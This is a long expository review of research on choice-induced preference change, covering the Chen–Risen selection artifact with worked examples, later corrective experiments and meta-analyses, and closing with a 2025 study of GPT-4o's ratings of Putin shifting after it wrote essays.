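In the first cycle, the toaster receives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 from the decision, −0.5 × 0.2 = −0.10 from the lamp and −0.5 × 0.3 = −0.15 from itself. These cancel out, so its activation stays at 0.3. The lamp receives −0.15 from the toaster and −0.10 from itself, a total of −0.25. Multiplying this by the lamp's resist value of 0.5 gives a net input of −0.125, and its new activation is 0.2 − 0.125 × 0.2 = 0.175. The weaker lamp now inhibits the toaster less, so the toaster begins to rise, which pushes the lamp down further.

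| Cycle | Toaster (chosen) | Lamp (rejected) | Spread | Consonance, without self-links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 0.00 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.300 | 0.175 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.304 | 0.154 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 0.381 | 0.060 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| 20 | 0.450 | 0.018 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| 40 | 0.493 | 0.001 | 0.39 | 0.25 |

The network settles with the toaster at 0.5 and the lamp at 0, a spread of 0.4. Without the link to the decision, both evaluations fall towards zero and the gap between them closes. If the decision supports the lamp instead, the lamp ends at 0.5 and the toaster at 0, a spread of 0.6. So in this network the choice itself causes the change, unlike in the selection artifact.

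Shultz and Lepper's full networks also produced spread, even when the researchers randomly varied the initial activations and weights by up to 100%. To represent Steele's self-affirmed participants, they halved the initial activations and weights, and the spread became smaller, as it had in the experiment. The model explains why a less active network should produce less spread, but the idea that affirming one's values reduces activity was the researchers' own assumption.

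*A Constraint Satisfaction Model of Cognitive Dissonance Phenomena* (Shultz and Lepper, 1992) applied an earlier version of the model to Brehm's experiment. The model produced more spread after close choices than after easy ones, and after a close choice, most of the change was a fall in the value of the rejected option. Shultz and Lepper thought this fit Brehm's data better than dissonance theory, which predicts only that the options move apart. In Brehm's corrected averages, however, the rejected option clearly fell more than the chosen one rose in only one of the two groups that made a close choice.

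The model also made a new prediction, which *Free choice and cognitive dissonance revisited* (Shultz, Léveillé and Lepper, 1999) tested with 13-year-olds choosing between posters. Ratings of the rejected poster fell sharply after a hard choice between two attractive posters, while ratings of the chosen poster rose sharply after a hard choice between two unattractive ones. This matched the simulations, but extreme ratings also tend to drift towards the middle, which Brehm had corrected for and which would shift ratings in the same directions.

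The network's "dissonance" is a number that the researchers calculate from its activations, and in the example above it is below zero from the start. Nothing in the network feels uneasy, so spread does not require discomfort, and observing spread is not enough to show that discomfort caused it.

However, the model cannot show that people change their minds without discomfort. A person might feel uneasy the whole time her thoughts are settling in a similar way, and Shultz and Lepper simulated the drug experiment with the same model by turning the network's activity up or down. The good fit is also limited evidence about how people think, because the researchers built each network by hand and used dissonance theory to decide which cognitions to include and how to link them.

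Read and Monroe (2007), in *Modeling Cognitive Dissonance Using a Recurrent Neural Network Model with Learning*, point out another limitation of the model, which is that only its activations change while its links stay the same. It can therefore describe a shift in opinion during an experiment, but not one that persists for weeks. Read and Monroe built a network whose links change with experience, and it reproduced attitude change in two other dissonance experiments, one with people who had praised a boring task for little money and one with children who had obeyed a mild warning not to play with a toy.

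## 2010: why ratings spread even when no preference changes

In *Rationalization and Cognitive Dissonance* (2008), the Yale economist Keith Chen criticised every earlier study of spread for treating ratings as perfectly precise measures of preference. He argued that if ratings are imprecise, the usual methods will find dissonance where there is none, even with a control group. Chen and the psychologist Jane Risen published a fuller version of the criticism in 2010, with a mathematical proof and two experiments.

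Chen and Risen start from assumptions that few psychologists would dispute. How much a person likes something influences both her rating of it and whether she chooses it, but the rating also contains some error. Her choice therefore gives researchers information about her liking that the first rating missed, and the same liking will influence her second rating. When researchers sort the options into chosen and rejected, they also separate options whose ratings will probably rise from those whose ratings will probably fall, even if her liking doesn't change.

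### Two products with the same rating

Suppose the toaster and the lamp are each worth either 4 or 6 to the student, with equal chance. Each rating she gives is one point too high or too low, again with equal chance. A product worth 4 therefore gets a 3 or a 5, and a product worth 6 gets a 5 or a 7. If she rates both products 5, the researcher cannot tell whether each is worth 4 or 6 to her.

She then chooses the product she truly likes more, or picks at random if she likes them equally. There are four equally likely cases.

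| Toaster's true value | Lamp's true value | Value of chosen product | Value of rejected product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| 6 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| | Average | 5.5 | 4.5 |

The errors in her second ratings average out to zero, so her expected ratings are 5.5 for the chosen product and 4.5 for the rejected one. She first rated both products 5, so the expected spread is (5.5 − 5) − (4.5 − 5) = 1.0, even though her liking for them has not changed.

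The spread depends on the matching first ratings as much as on the choice. If the researcher had offered the toaster and the lamp to every student, regardless of their ratings, the chosen product would have averaged 5.5 the first time as well, and the expected spread would have been zero. By using only pairs with equal ratings, the researcher selects cases in which errors in the first ratings cancelled any real difference. The choice then reveals that difference, and it appears in the second ratings because they contain new errors.

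In a control group that rates the two products twice without choosing, both products will average 5 on the second rating, a gap of zero. Comparing this with the choosers' gap of 1.0 would make it look as if choosing had changed their preferences.

### The general formula

In practice, liking can take many values and people sometimes choose the option they like less. Suppose that among products with the same first rating, true liking follows a normal distribution with variance v. When the student chooses, she compares her liking for the two products, but a passing mood or a lapse of attention adds random noise with variance s² to each.

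Let D be the true difference in liking between the toaster and the lamp, and Y the noisy difference that decides her choice. Both have mean zero. D has variance 2v, and Y has variance 2(v + s²). She takes the toaster if Y is positive and the lamp if negative, so |Y| is how much better the chosen product seemed to her at that moment.

Part of that apparent advantage is noise. For normal variables, the expected true difference is a fixed share of the apparent one:

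E[D | Y] = v / (v + s²) × Y

The average absolute value of a normal variable with mean zero is its standard deviation times √(2/π), which gives

E|Y| = √(2/π) × √(2(v + s²)) = 2 × √((v + s²) / π)

Multiplying this by the share v / (v + s²) gives the average true advantage of the chosen product. The first ratings were equal and the errors in the second ratings average out, so this is also the expected spread:

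expected spread = 2v / √(π(v + s²))

| Variance of true liking, v | Choice noise, s² | Expected spread |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.13 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.56 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.56 |
| 0 | any positive value | 0 |

The two-value example also has a variance of 1 and no choice noise, and its spread of 1.0 is close to the 1.13 in the first row.

The artifact grows with v, which is large when products with the same rating differ a lot in how much the student really likes them. It disappears if the ratings are perfectly precise, because equal ratings would then mean equal liking. Choice noise makes the artifact smaller, and it would vanish if she tossed a coin or chose without knowing what the options were, because her choice would then be unrelated to her preferences.

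The formula omits error in the second rating because that error scatters individual results without shifting their average. But when Izuma and Murayama simulated ratings on a 10-point scale, the artifact first grew and then shrank as they added noise to both ratings. They attributed the decline to noise in the second rating. The difference may arise because very noisy ratings pile up at the ends of a limited scale, which the formula ignores.

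With no choice noise, the formula is the same as Lee and Daunizeau's for two options that start out tied, except that v replaces their measure of how far mental effort moves the values. The size of the spread therefore cannot show whether liking changed during deliberation or did not change at all.

### Monkeys and the Monty Hall problem

The mistake is easiest to see in Egan and colleagues' experiment with four-year-olds and capuchin monkeys, which used a simplified version of the procedure. Selinger and Tapp (2018), in *On the Mathematics of the Free-Choice Paradigm*, write that this simplified version finally led to the mistake's discovery. Egan and colleagues assumed that, if choosing A over B had no effect, subjects would then pick the rejected B as often as a third item, C.

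Subjects who like three items to even slightly different degrees must rank them in one of six orders: ABC, ACB, BAC, BCA, CAB or CBA. Choosing A over B leaves ABC, ACB and CAB. C ranks above B in two of these three orders, so subjects whose preferences never change should choose C over B about two thirds of the time. If the experimenter instead hands over A at random, all six orders remain possible, and subjects should choose B and C equally often.

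Chen and Risen compare the mistake to a common error in the Monty Hall problem, a puzzle based on the game show *Let's Make a Deal*. A contestant picks one of three doors, which hide a car and two goats (Math Goes Pop, *Math in the News*, 2008). The host then opens another door that hides a goat and offers a switch. Switching wins the car two thirds of the time, because the host knows where the car is and never opens that door, but many people think it makes no difference. In both cases, people treat an informed selection as if it were random. Tierney (2008) brought the comparison to a wide audience in a New York Times column, *And Behind Door No. 1, a Fatal Flaw*.

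Subjects who always choose what they prefer would take C two thirds of the time. If they chose against their preference 10% of the time, they would take C in about 61% of cases, and if they did so 20% of the time, in 56%. The children took C 63.0% of the time and the monkeys 60.0%, as one would expect from fixed preferences and a few mistakes.

The researchers' tests for equal liking were too coarse to rule out such preferences. Two stickers that a child matches to the same face can still differ in appeal, as can two colours of sweet that a monkey fetches about equally quickly. But the argument doesn't explain why the monkeys preferred a colour after the experimenter withheld it, since fixed preferences predict an even split in that case.

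In 2008 Chen argued that several prominent studies, correctly interpreted, were evidence against choice-induced dissonance. The 2010 article makes the weaker claim that the child and monkey results fail to demonstrate it. This claim is safer because the correct benchmark depends on how often the subjects chose against their preferences, which nobody had measured.

### Chen and Risen's experiments

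To show that the artifact occurs in practice, Chen and Risen looked for spread before people had made a choice. In their first experiment, 80 University of Chicago students ranked 15 postcard-sized art prints. Half then chose between the prints they had ranked 7th and 9th, made five more choices between pairs of new prints, and ranked the original 15 again. The other half chose only between new prints, ranked the original 15 again, and then chose between the prints they had first ranked 7th and 9th. All the students knew they would receive one of their choices as a full-sized poster.

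In the second experiment, 100 students followed the same two orders but made only one choice before the second ranking and one after it. They knew they would receive whatever they chose.

| Experiment | Spread, choice between the rankings | Spread, choice after both rankings | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (80 students) | 2.20 | 1.75 | 0.45 |
| Second (100 students) | 1.94 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

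All four spreads were significantly above zero. In the groups that chose last, the spread appeared before the choice, so the choice cannot have caused it. The students also could not have been preparing for the choice, since they did not know they would have to choose between those two prints.

Chen and Risen also analysed the first experiment in the traditional way, ignoring what the second group later chose. Following Brehm, they kept only the 28 students in the standard order who had taken their 7th-ranked print, and compared them with all 40 students in the second group. The 7th print gained 1.36 places on the 9th among the 28 students and lost 0.10 in the second group, a statistically significant difference (p = .046). A researcher using this method would have reported that choosing had changed people's preferences. But among the 29 students in the second group who later took their 7th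 print, it had gained 1.14 places before they chose.

In the first experiment, students who went against their first ranking and chose the 9th print made up less than a third of each group but accounted for more than half of its total spread. Their rankings also help rule out another explanation, that ranking one print above another creates dissonance of its own. If that caused the spread, the 7th print should have gained on the 9th for everyone, but students who later chose the 9th print had moved it up.

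The rankings might also have changed because people's tastes drifted, rather than because of measurement error. Chen and Risen argue that error must play a part because the first ranking still helped to predict the choice after taking the second into account, but their own counts do not show that it helped. Of the 31 students in the second group who again ranked the 7th print above the 9th, 28 chose the 7th (90%). Of the nine who reversed the order, eight chose the 9th (89%). The second ranking therefore predicted the choice about equally well whether or not it agreed with the first. The main finding holds either way, because any drift in the second group's tastes before the second ranking also came before the choice.

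The experiments are less informative about whether choosing has an effect of its own. In the first, the difference of 0.45 places between the two orders could easily be due to chance. But each choice had only about an 8% chance of determining the poster, so students may have felt little need to justify it. The standard deviations also imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.9 to 1.8 places, which includes effects larger than the one in the second experiment. In that experiment, the prize was certain and the difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = .06).

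Selinger and Tapp point out that even a clear difference between the two orders would not prove that liking had changed. Having to choose may make people think more carefully about the two options and rank them more accurately afterwards. People who choose last give their second ranking without this extra thought. In the most extreme case, where the first ranking is random and the choice perfectly accurate, this effect alone would produce a difference of 5.3 places. With milder noise the difference was only 0.01, so the effect is unlikely to explain much of the result in Chen and Risen's second experiment.

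### Corrections to the theorem

Chen and Risen's theorem states that fixed preferences produce positive spread whatever the gap between the first ratings. Alós-Ferrer and Shi showed that this is wrong. The proof assumes that the gap will be just as large, on average, in the second ratings. But a large gap is often partly due to error and tends to shrink when people rate again.

In one of their examples, the true value of one item is between 1 and 3, the true value of the other is between 2 and 4, and each rating is off by at most one point. Someone can rate the items 0 and 5 only if their true values are 1 and 4, so her second ratings will differ by 3 on average rather than 5. If she also chooses the higher-rated item, as most people would, her expected spread is −2.

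This shrinkage, known as regression to the mean, works against the selection artifact. Alós-Ferrer and Shi used the same items to construct a counterexample in which the first ratings differ by two points. In it, a rating is one point too high 20% of the time and one point too low 20% of the time, and people choose against their preference 10% of the time. With these error rates, Alós-Ferrer and Shi's equations give an average spread of −0.2, even though no preference changes.

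Chen and Risen knew about the shrinkage. They call the equal-gap assumption a simplification, and their appendix contains a version of the theorem that compares choosers with people who rate twice without choosing. In the counterexample, the comparison group's spread would average −0.33, so the choosers would still show more spread, as the appendix predicts.

Alós-Ferrer and Shi argue that the appendix version is also wrong, but their example is less convincing. They use two items with equal first ratings and calculate the comparison group's spread as if everyone had chosen the item that people generally like more. With equal ratings, no higher-rated item justifies that direction. If the direction were assigned at random, the comparison group's average spread would be zero, and the choosers would again show more spread.

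Alós-Ferrer and Shi proved that when the first ratings are equal, the artifact is always positive under a few mild conditions. Ratings must be right on average, people must be more likely than not to choose what they prefer, and the errors in the ratings must be independent of the errors in the choice. It must also be possible for people to like equally rated options differently. The formula above is one case of this result.

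Selinger and Tapp found that the positive and negative cases balance exactly. They simulated people who rank 12 objects with some random error and calculated the expected spread for every pair of positions. Some of their results follow.

| Positions in the first ranking | Expected spread with fixed preferences |
|---|---|
| 6th and 7th | 0.70 |
| 7th and 9th | 0.38 |
| 4th and 8th | 0.08 |
| 3rd and 8th | 0.00 |
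| 2nd and 9th | −0.16 |
| 1st and 12th | −1.03 |

Across all 66 pairs, the values add up to zero. If preferences are fixed, the two rankings are interchangeable, and swapping them would turn every positive spread into a negative one of the same size. The average must therefore be zero unless researchers use the first ranking to decide which pair to offer. Researchers who want a difficult choice use it to pick close pairs, for which the artifact is positive.

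Alós-Ferrer and Shi conclude that the older evidence is still informative. They argue that if fixed preferences can produce spread in either direction, decades of consistently positive results probably reflect a real effect. Most of those experiments used close pairs, which weakens this argument. Alós-Ferrer and Shi acknowledge this, and also that researchers may not have published negative results. Brehm's 1956 results are especially open to doubt because his correction for the drift of extreme ratings removed much of the downward bias but left the upward one, and because he excluded students who had chosen their lower-rated product.

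### Which conclusions lost support

The artifact also produces more spread after close choices than after easy ones, a pattern that Brehm and later researchers took as support for dissonance theory. When two options start far apart, nearly everyone picks the higher-rated one, so the choice adds little information to the first ratings. Izuma and Murayama confirmed this by simulating people with fixed preferences, who showed clear spread after close choices and almost none after easy ones.

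Their simulation also reproduced a pattern that Shultz, Léveillé and Lepper had found with posters, in which the rejected option's rating falls when both options are attractive and the chosen option's rating rises when both are unattractive. That pattern therefore no longer favours Shultz and colleagues' network model over one in which nobody's preferences change.

The amnesia study also became much weaker evidence. Chen and Risen note that students in their own experiments who chose only after ranking the prints twice still showed spread. Like the amnesia patients, these students had no memory of a choice when they ranked the prints again, because they had not yet made one. The second set of prints in the amnesia study is not an adequate control, because nobody had chosen between them. The study's researchers assumed that anyone who chose against their ranking in one set would have done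 so in the other, but that assumption does not show which print in the second set a person really preferred.

A difference in spread between groups may still reflect preference change if researchers assign people to the groups at random and the groups' ratings and choices are equally noisy, because the artifact should then be equally large in each group. In the Mannheim experiment with paperbacks, for example, the positive spread in each group is no longer evidence of preference change, but the differences between delays might still be.

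However, a treatment or a cultural background may affect the noise. Chen and Risen suggest that people who have just affirmed their values might know their preferences better and rank more consistently, which would reduce the artifact. Japanese participants' choices might depend less on personal taste, which would have the same effect. They concede that the artifact gives no obvious reason to expect either difference. Researchers can partly check for such differences by comparing how often each group chooses against its first ranking and how consistently it ranks the items outside the choice.

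Selinger and Tapp doubt that all such findings can be explained without dissonance. In one of their examples, a 1970 study by Brehm and Jones, people chose between music albums, one of which came with free cinema tickets. Some people knew beforehand that one album came with tickets, but not which one. Those who knew and then won the tickets showed less spread than everyone else. Noise in the choice cannot easily explain this, because people who knew about the tickets but did not win them had chosen under the same conditions.

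In studies that relate spread to personality or brain activity, differences in spread between people may partly reflect how noisy their answers are. Izuma and Murayama estimate from one brain-imaging experiment that ordinary spread explains only about 28% of the variation between people in true preference change.

The criticism mostly does not apply to induced-compliance experiments. In a well-known 1967 version by Linder, Cooper and Jones, everyone who learned about the essay agreed to write it, so agreeing did not separate people with different attitudes the way choosing between two products does. Dissonance theory could therefore still hold even if the free-choice paradigm is flawed.

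The artifact also doesn't rule out an effect of choosing on preferences. A choice can both reveal a preference and strengthen it, and the ordinary measure would then combine the two. Tierney reported in 2008 that Chen himself thought people might still rationalise their choices, and his second experiment with Risen hinted at an effect beyond the artifact. To measure that effect, researchers have to estimate the artifact and subtract it, as the rate-rate-choose order allows, or prevent people's existing preferences from determining their choices.

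## Experiments that separate real change from the artifact

After 2010, some researchers measured the artifact and subtracted it. Others took the choice out of people's hands, or steered it without their noticing.

### Subtracting the artifact

Researchers measure the artifact with the rate-rate-choose order and subtract it from the spread in the rate-choose-rate order. In Chen and Risen's two experiments, the remaining spread did not differ clearly from zero.

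Izuma, Matsumoto and colleagues (2010), in *Neural correlates of cognitive dissonance and choice-induced preference change*, scanned people's brains and compared choices made between two ratings with choices made after both. The spread was larger when the choice came between the ratings. Activity in the striatum, a region that responds to rewards, changed in the same way, which makes it less likely that people had only adjusted their answers to look consistent.

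A brain scan does not avoid the artifact. If the student liked the toaster more than her first rating showed, her striatum may also respond more strongly to it in a second session, whether or not she has chosen it in between. The study relies on its control order to guard against the artifact, but the ratings provide only modest support in that comparison. Izuma and Murayama, who both worked on the study, note that the difference is significant only in a one-tailed test, which checks for a difference only in the predicted direction.

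Izuma and colleagues also report that activity in the anterior cingulate and dorsolateral prefrontal cortex followed the degree of dissonance from trial to trial. This is not direct evidence of discomfort, because both regions also respond to demanding tasks that involve no dissonance. *Neuromodulation of choice-induced preference changes* describes an attempt to alter the effect by passing a weak current through the posterior medial frontal cortex, which includes part of the cingulate. Preferences for rejected items changed less after real stimulation than after sham stimulation (a standardised difference of 0.28), but the comparison included only 17 people.

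Subtraction also requires ratings and choices to be equally noisy in both orders, which is hard to guarantee over long periods. In *Is Choice-Induced Preference Change Long Lasting?* (2012), Sharot, Fleming and colleagues had people rate holiday destinations again soon after choosing and again about three years later. For the control order, the same people made further choices at the end of the later session.

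Izuma and Murayama object that a choice made three years after the first rating may be more or less noisy than one made on the same day. They add that the two orders differed significantly in the first session, but that the article reports no such difference for the later session. The study is therefore stronger evidence for an immediate effect than for a lasting one.

Even perfectly subtracting the artifact would not show whether the change happened before or after the choice. A student choosing between the toaster and the lamp may revise her opinion of them while she deliberates, as Lee and Daunizeau propose, which would increase the spread only in the rate-choose-rate order. To isolate what happens after a choice, researchers also have to remove the deliberation.

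### Choosing without seeing the options

Sharot, Velasquez and Dolan (2010), in *Do Decisions Shape Preference?*, did this by having people choose between options they could not see. Their 21 participants rated 80 holiday destinations by how happy they would be to spend next year's holiday there, from 1 (unhappy) to 6 (extremely happy). The researchers then told them the study was about subliminal decisions and showed them an article on the subject to make this believable. The researchers said that two destinations would flash up in each trial for two milliseconds, too briefly to see consciously, and that participants would press a key for the one they preferred.

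In fact the screen showed only strings of symbols. After she pressed the left or right key, it showed two destinations, usually ones she had rated equally, with a star above the one on the side she had picked. Her liking for Greece or Thailand could not have influenced which key she pressed, so the artifact should be zero.

Ratings of the selected destinations rose by at most about a tenth of a point (p < .03), while those of the rejected ones did not change. The spread, which is the difference between the two changes, was not significant by the usual standard (p < .10).

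Two further groups, of 19 and 20 people, watched a computer make a random selection and pressed a key to show which destination it had picked. Their ratings did not change significantly. Sharot and colleagues concluded that people must believe they made the decision themselves for their preferences to change. A regression on all three groups supported this, but the procedure selected the best-fitting combination of variables, which tends to make a result look stronger than it is. When Izuma and Murayama directly compared the spread with and without a choice, the difference was again significant only with a one-tailed test.

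Another difficulty is the cover story, in which people's key presses reveal their unconscious preferences. Someone who believes it has apparently learned that she prefers Greece to Thailand, so it would be reasonable for her to raise her rating of Greece. Sharot and colleagues accept that self-perception theory explains their result as well as dissonance theory does.

In *I Choose, Therefore I Like*, Nakamura and Kawabata (2013) used the same method with 240 computer-generated faces and varied what people were asked to pick. When 20 people chose the face they preferred, their ratings of the chosen faces rose and their ratings of the others did not, and this time the difference was clear (p < .005). Another 20 people picked the face they did not prefer, and neither set of ratings changed. Choosing the rounder face also had no effect.

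Dissonance theory suggests that marking a face as unpreferred should make people like it less. Nakamura and Kawabata considered whether picking out any face might make people like it more, which could have cancelled this effect. Picking out rounder faces did not raise their ratings, which counts against this possibility. In a fourth experiment, the preference change remained after people learned that their choices had been random. People who had simply drawn a conclusion from their choices should then have withdrawn it, although people often keep beliefs after losing the reason for them.

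Miyagi, Miyatani and Nakao (2017), in *Relation between choice-induced preference change and depression*, found no effect in 44 Japanese students who chose between landscape photographs. Preference changes for the chosen and rejected pictures did not differ (p = .62). The researchers also excluded 13 of the 84 people in their combined data from two experiments because those people had not believed the cover story.

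Dividing each t statistic by the square root of the sample size gives standardised effects of about 0.39 for the destinations, 0.74 for the preferred faces and −0.08 for the landscapes. Their average, weighted by sample size, is about 0.23. This average is rough because it rests on only 85 people.

Egan and colleagues had already tried blind choices with children and capuchins in the follow-up to their 2007 experiment. Izuma and Murayama considered those choices sound but objected to how the researchers tested preferences afterward. The researchers gave the children a second blind choice, which cannot reveal a preference, and gave the monkeys ten ordinary choices, during which the monkeys' preferences might have changed again.

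Researchers can also swap the options after an open choice, as in the experiment with jams (choice blindness). The artifact then works against the predicted result, because a person probably preferred the option she really chose. If her rating of the other option rises, an existing preference is unlikely to be the cause. Izuma and Murayama count work by Johansson and colleagues among the well-crafted studies that found a real change. However, as with the blind choices, the experimenter gives people false information about their own preferences.

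### Steering the choice

Carlos Alós-Ferrer and colleagues tried in 2012 to avoid both the artifact and the deception. Suppose the student rates the toaster and the lamp 5 each. The researchers ask her to choose between the toaster and a radio she rated 3, and between the lamp and a coffee-maker she rated 7. She will probably take the toaster and turn down the lamp. The toaster then counts as chosen and the lamp as rejected, although she never chose between them.

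Izuma and Murayama point out that some of the artifact survives because the researchers dropped cases in which people did not choose as expected. In the earlier example, each product is truly worth 4 or 6 to a student and each rating is one point too high or too low, so the radio must be worth 4 and the coffee-maker 6. She always takes the toaster over the radio if the toaster is worth 6, and takes it half the time if it is worth 4. Among students who take the toaster, its average value is therefore 5.33. By the same reasoning, the lamp is worth 4.67 on average to those who turn it down for the coffee-maker. The expected spread in their second ratings is therefore 0.67 even if their liking does not change, compared with 1.0 for a direct choice between the toaster and the lamp.

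The remedy is to keep every student in the analysis and count the toaster as chosen and the lamp as rejected, whatever each student actually chose. Both products are then worth 5 on average, so the artifact disappears. Medical researchers do something similar when they compare patients by the treatment they were assigned, whether or not they took it. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues ran this kind of analysis as a check and still found a significant change.

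This is good evidence that an effect exists, but the method cannot measure its size because it counts some rejected products as chosen. The method also doesn't rule out that the toaster gained from appearing next to a worse product and the lamp lost from appearing next to a better one.

### Pooled results

Most of these experiments were too small to detect a modest effect reliably. Researchers need about 230 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.26 standard deviations between them. Chen and Risen had 40 and 50. Pooling the studies gives a better estimate.

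| Pooled studies | Number | Average effect (standard deviations) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older studies without a correction | 18 | 0.61 | 0.55 to 0.66 |
| Corrected studies, Izuma and Murayama | 4 | 0.26 | 0.10 to 0.42 |
| Corrected studies, Enisman and colleagues | 43 | 0.40 | 0.32 to 0.49 |

The first row comes from a 2011 meta-analysis by Kenworthy and colleagues, which Izuma and Murayama used for comparison. The four results they analyzed themselves were the two by Chen and Risen, one from the brain-imaging study and one from the study of blind holiday choices. The holiday study did not report everything they needed to calculate its effect, so they used one value from the brain-imaging study.

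In 2021, Enisman and colleagues analysed ten times as many studies with several methods, including a Bayesian one, and concluded that choosing does change preferences. They found no evidence that publication bias, the tendency of journals and researchers to leave null results unpublished, explained the effect.

Their figure is the best available average, but it may be somewhat too high. The studies averaged about 51 participants, and checks for publication bias can miss unpublished results when most studies are small. Weaknesses in the studies' designs also affect the average. For instance, if a cover story gives people a reason to revise their ratings, pooling many studies that use it will not remove the problem.

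Holden (2013), in *Do Choices Affect Preferences?*, argued that researchers had misread experiments like the one with four-year-olds. In his own experiment, participants compared the items directly, and he found no evidence that choosing changed their preferences.

### A large test with real money

In *Does choice change preferences?*, Alós-Ferrer and Granic (2021) tested whether choosing is enough to change a preference. They called such a change the mere choice effect. They objected that earlier evidence for it relied on deception, hypothetical choices and vaguely described options, such as holiday destinations identified only by name. The journal reviewed their plan before they collected any data.

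One study used lotteries with stated prizes and probabilities. One target lottery, for example, paid £4.70 with a probability of 32% and £1.50 otherwise. Some participants first chose between this lottery and one with the same prizes but only a 27% chance of £4.70. Anyone who prefers more money should choose the target. For other participants, the alternative had a 37% chance of £4.70, so they should reject the target. Randomly assigning the alternative therefore determined whether a person chose or rejected the target, without deception.

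Everyone then chose between the target and a new lottery that was neither clearly better nor clearly worse, which paid £3.70 with a 38% chance and £1.70 otherwise. If choosing something makes it more attractive, people who had chosen the target earlier should pick it more often than people who had rejected it.

Each participant made eight obvious choices, one for each target, and then eight real ones. At the end, the software drew one of the 16 choices at random and played the lottery the participant had chosen for money. In other versions, the researchers changed the larger prize by 20 pence instead of changing its probability. They also used alternatives that were worse or better than both the target and the new lottery. This tested whether the target gained only from having appeared next to something slightly worse.

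Alós-Ferrer and Granic recruited 720 people in Britain for the two main groups. They lost the data of two and, as planned, excluded 132 who had picked a plainly worse lottery at least once. This left 586 people, of whom 298 had chosen the targets and 288 had rejected them. They had wanted 650 for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations.

| Earlier experience with the target lotteries | People | Average number of targets picked, out of 8 |
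|---|---|---|
| Chose them | 298 | 6.05 |
| Rejected them | 288 | 6.02 |
| Had not seen them | 95 | 6.06 |

The difference between the first two groups was not significant (p = .37), and including the people who had made mistakes did not change the conclusion. The standard error implies that earlier choices changed how often people picked the targets by between −3 and +4 percentage points. In the third group, a separate sample of 120 people, merely having seen a lottery made no difference either.

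Four of the eight final choices left little room for an increase because they were easy, and between 86% and 98% of people picked the target in each. In the four difficult pairs, people who had chosen the target earlier picked it up to 3 percentage points more often, but this could easily be due to chance. The method might also miss a small increase in liking that would show up in a rating but not change a decision.

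More importantly, the first eight choices involved no sacrifice. Someone who takes a 32% chance of £4.70 over a 27% chance gives up nothing, so Festinger's theory predicts almost no dissonance and no spread. Their result is strong evidence that picking something is not enough to make people like it more, at least when the options are fully described and money is at stake. But it has little bearing on harder choices, such as when a student has to give up an attractive lamp, and Alós-Ferrer and Granic acknowledge that choices with a real trade-off might still change preferences.

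### Infants, and spread without a choice

Chen and Risen's criticism had removed the best evidence that very young children change their preferences after choosing. *When Not Choosing Leads to Not Liking* reports seven free-choice experiments with 189 infants who could not yet talk. The infants' later choices showed a change in preference like that of adults. The researchers concluded that neither an attraction to new things nor the infants' existing attitudes explained this pattern.

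Existing attitudes could explain the results with four-year-olds. If the controls in the infant experiments ruled them out, the infant results would support a real effect in people with very little experience of making decisions, and would count against Aronson's view that spread depends on a threat to one's self-image. But the experiments averaged 27 infants each, and they tested whether infants avoid what they rejected, not whether they come to like what they chose.

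Munz, Greenberg and Morwitz (2024), in *Spreading of Alternatives Without a Perception of Choice*, question whether people need to choose for spread to occur. In an earlier version from 2019, they concluded from three studies that spread requires neither choosing nor believing that one has chosen. They propose that people can rationalise in much the same way without choosing.

Izuma and Murayama describe an older study in which Lyubomirsky and Ross asked high-school seniors to evaluate colleges before and after admission decisions. The students, especially the happier ones, thought less of colleges that had turned them down. The selection artifact cannot explain this, because the colleges made the decisions.

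Other results suggest that an outcome alone does not change liking. Brehm's students did not come to like a product more when they received it as a gift, and people who watched a computer pick their holiday did not change their ratings. One possible reason is that people only rationalise outcomes that matter to them, and a college's rejection matters more than a hypothetical holiday picked by a computer. If Munz and colleagues are right, a real change in liking after a choice may be a reaction to gaining one thing and losing another, which usually results from choosing but can happen without it.

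### How large an effect to expect

A reasonable estimate of the preference change after a real choice between two attractive options is 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations. This range includes the pooled averages of 0.26 and 0.40, and its lower end allows for some unpublished null results and imperfect controls. For a choice with an obvious answer, the best estimate is close to zero.

An effect of this size is hard to see in any one person. If two groups differ by 0.4 standard deviations, a random member of the higher group will score above a random member of the lower group about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. With a difference of 0.26 standard deviations, this happens about 57% of the time.

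The real change is much smaller than the spread in the ordinary rate-choose-rate order. In Chen and Risen's experiments, what remained after subtracting the artifact was about a fifth of the total spread in one case and half in the other. If the same held for the student whose ratings of the toaster and the lamp moved apart by two points, choosing would account for between 0.4 and 1 point of that, and the rest would have appeared anyway.

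## 2025: GPT-4o's attitude change and the dispute over dissonance

In *Kernels of Selfhood*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) reported that after GPT-4o, the OpenAI model ChatGPT used at the time, wrote an essay about a politician, its ratings of him shifted towards the essay's position. The ratings shifted further when the researchers told the model that it could choose which side to argue. They took this effect of choice as a sign that the model had developed something that functions like a human sense of self.

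The experiment is a form of induced compliance, so it measures how far opinion shifts towards an essay's position, not spread. It also uses "choice" in a different sense. The student's choice is the act of picking the toaster and giving up the lamp. In induced compliance, the act is writing the essay, and choice means the freedom to refuse or to argue the other side. According to dissonance theory, people with that freedom cannot blame the essay on an order, so they have more reason to bring their opinion into line with it. The experiment is relevant to spread only because it tests whether having a choice affects a later evaluation.

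### Essays for and against Putin

In the first study, the researchers held 150 conversations with GPT-4o on the ChatGPT website in October 2024, with its memory feature turned off. The model wrote about 600 words in favour of Vladimir Putin in 50 of them, wrote against him in another 50, and wrote about the normal distribution in the remaining 50, the control group. For the Putin essays, the researchers told the model that it could freely choose a side, but that they already had some essays on one side and needed more on the other. Dissonance researchers often use such wording with people because it steers them towards one side while letting them feel free to choose.

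The researchers then announced an unrelated task and asked the model to ignore the essay and give its "true perceptions". It rated Putin from 1 to 7 on four questions about his overall leadership, his impact on Russia, his economic policies and whether he was visionary or short-sighted. The researchers asked each question in a separate branch of the conversation, so that no answer could influence another. They combined the four answers into a score with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across all conversations. The average score was 1.04 after essays for Putin, 0.00 in the control group and −1.03 after essays against him.

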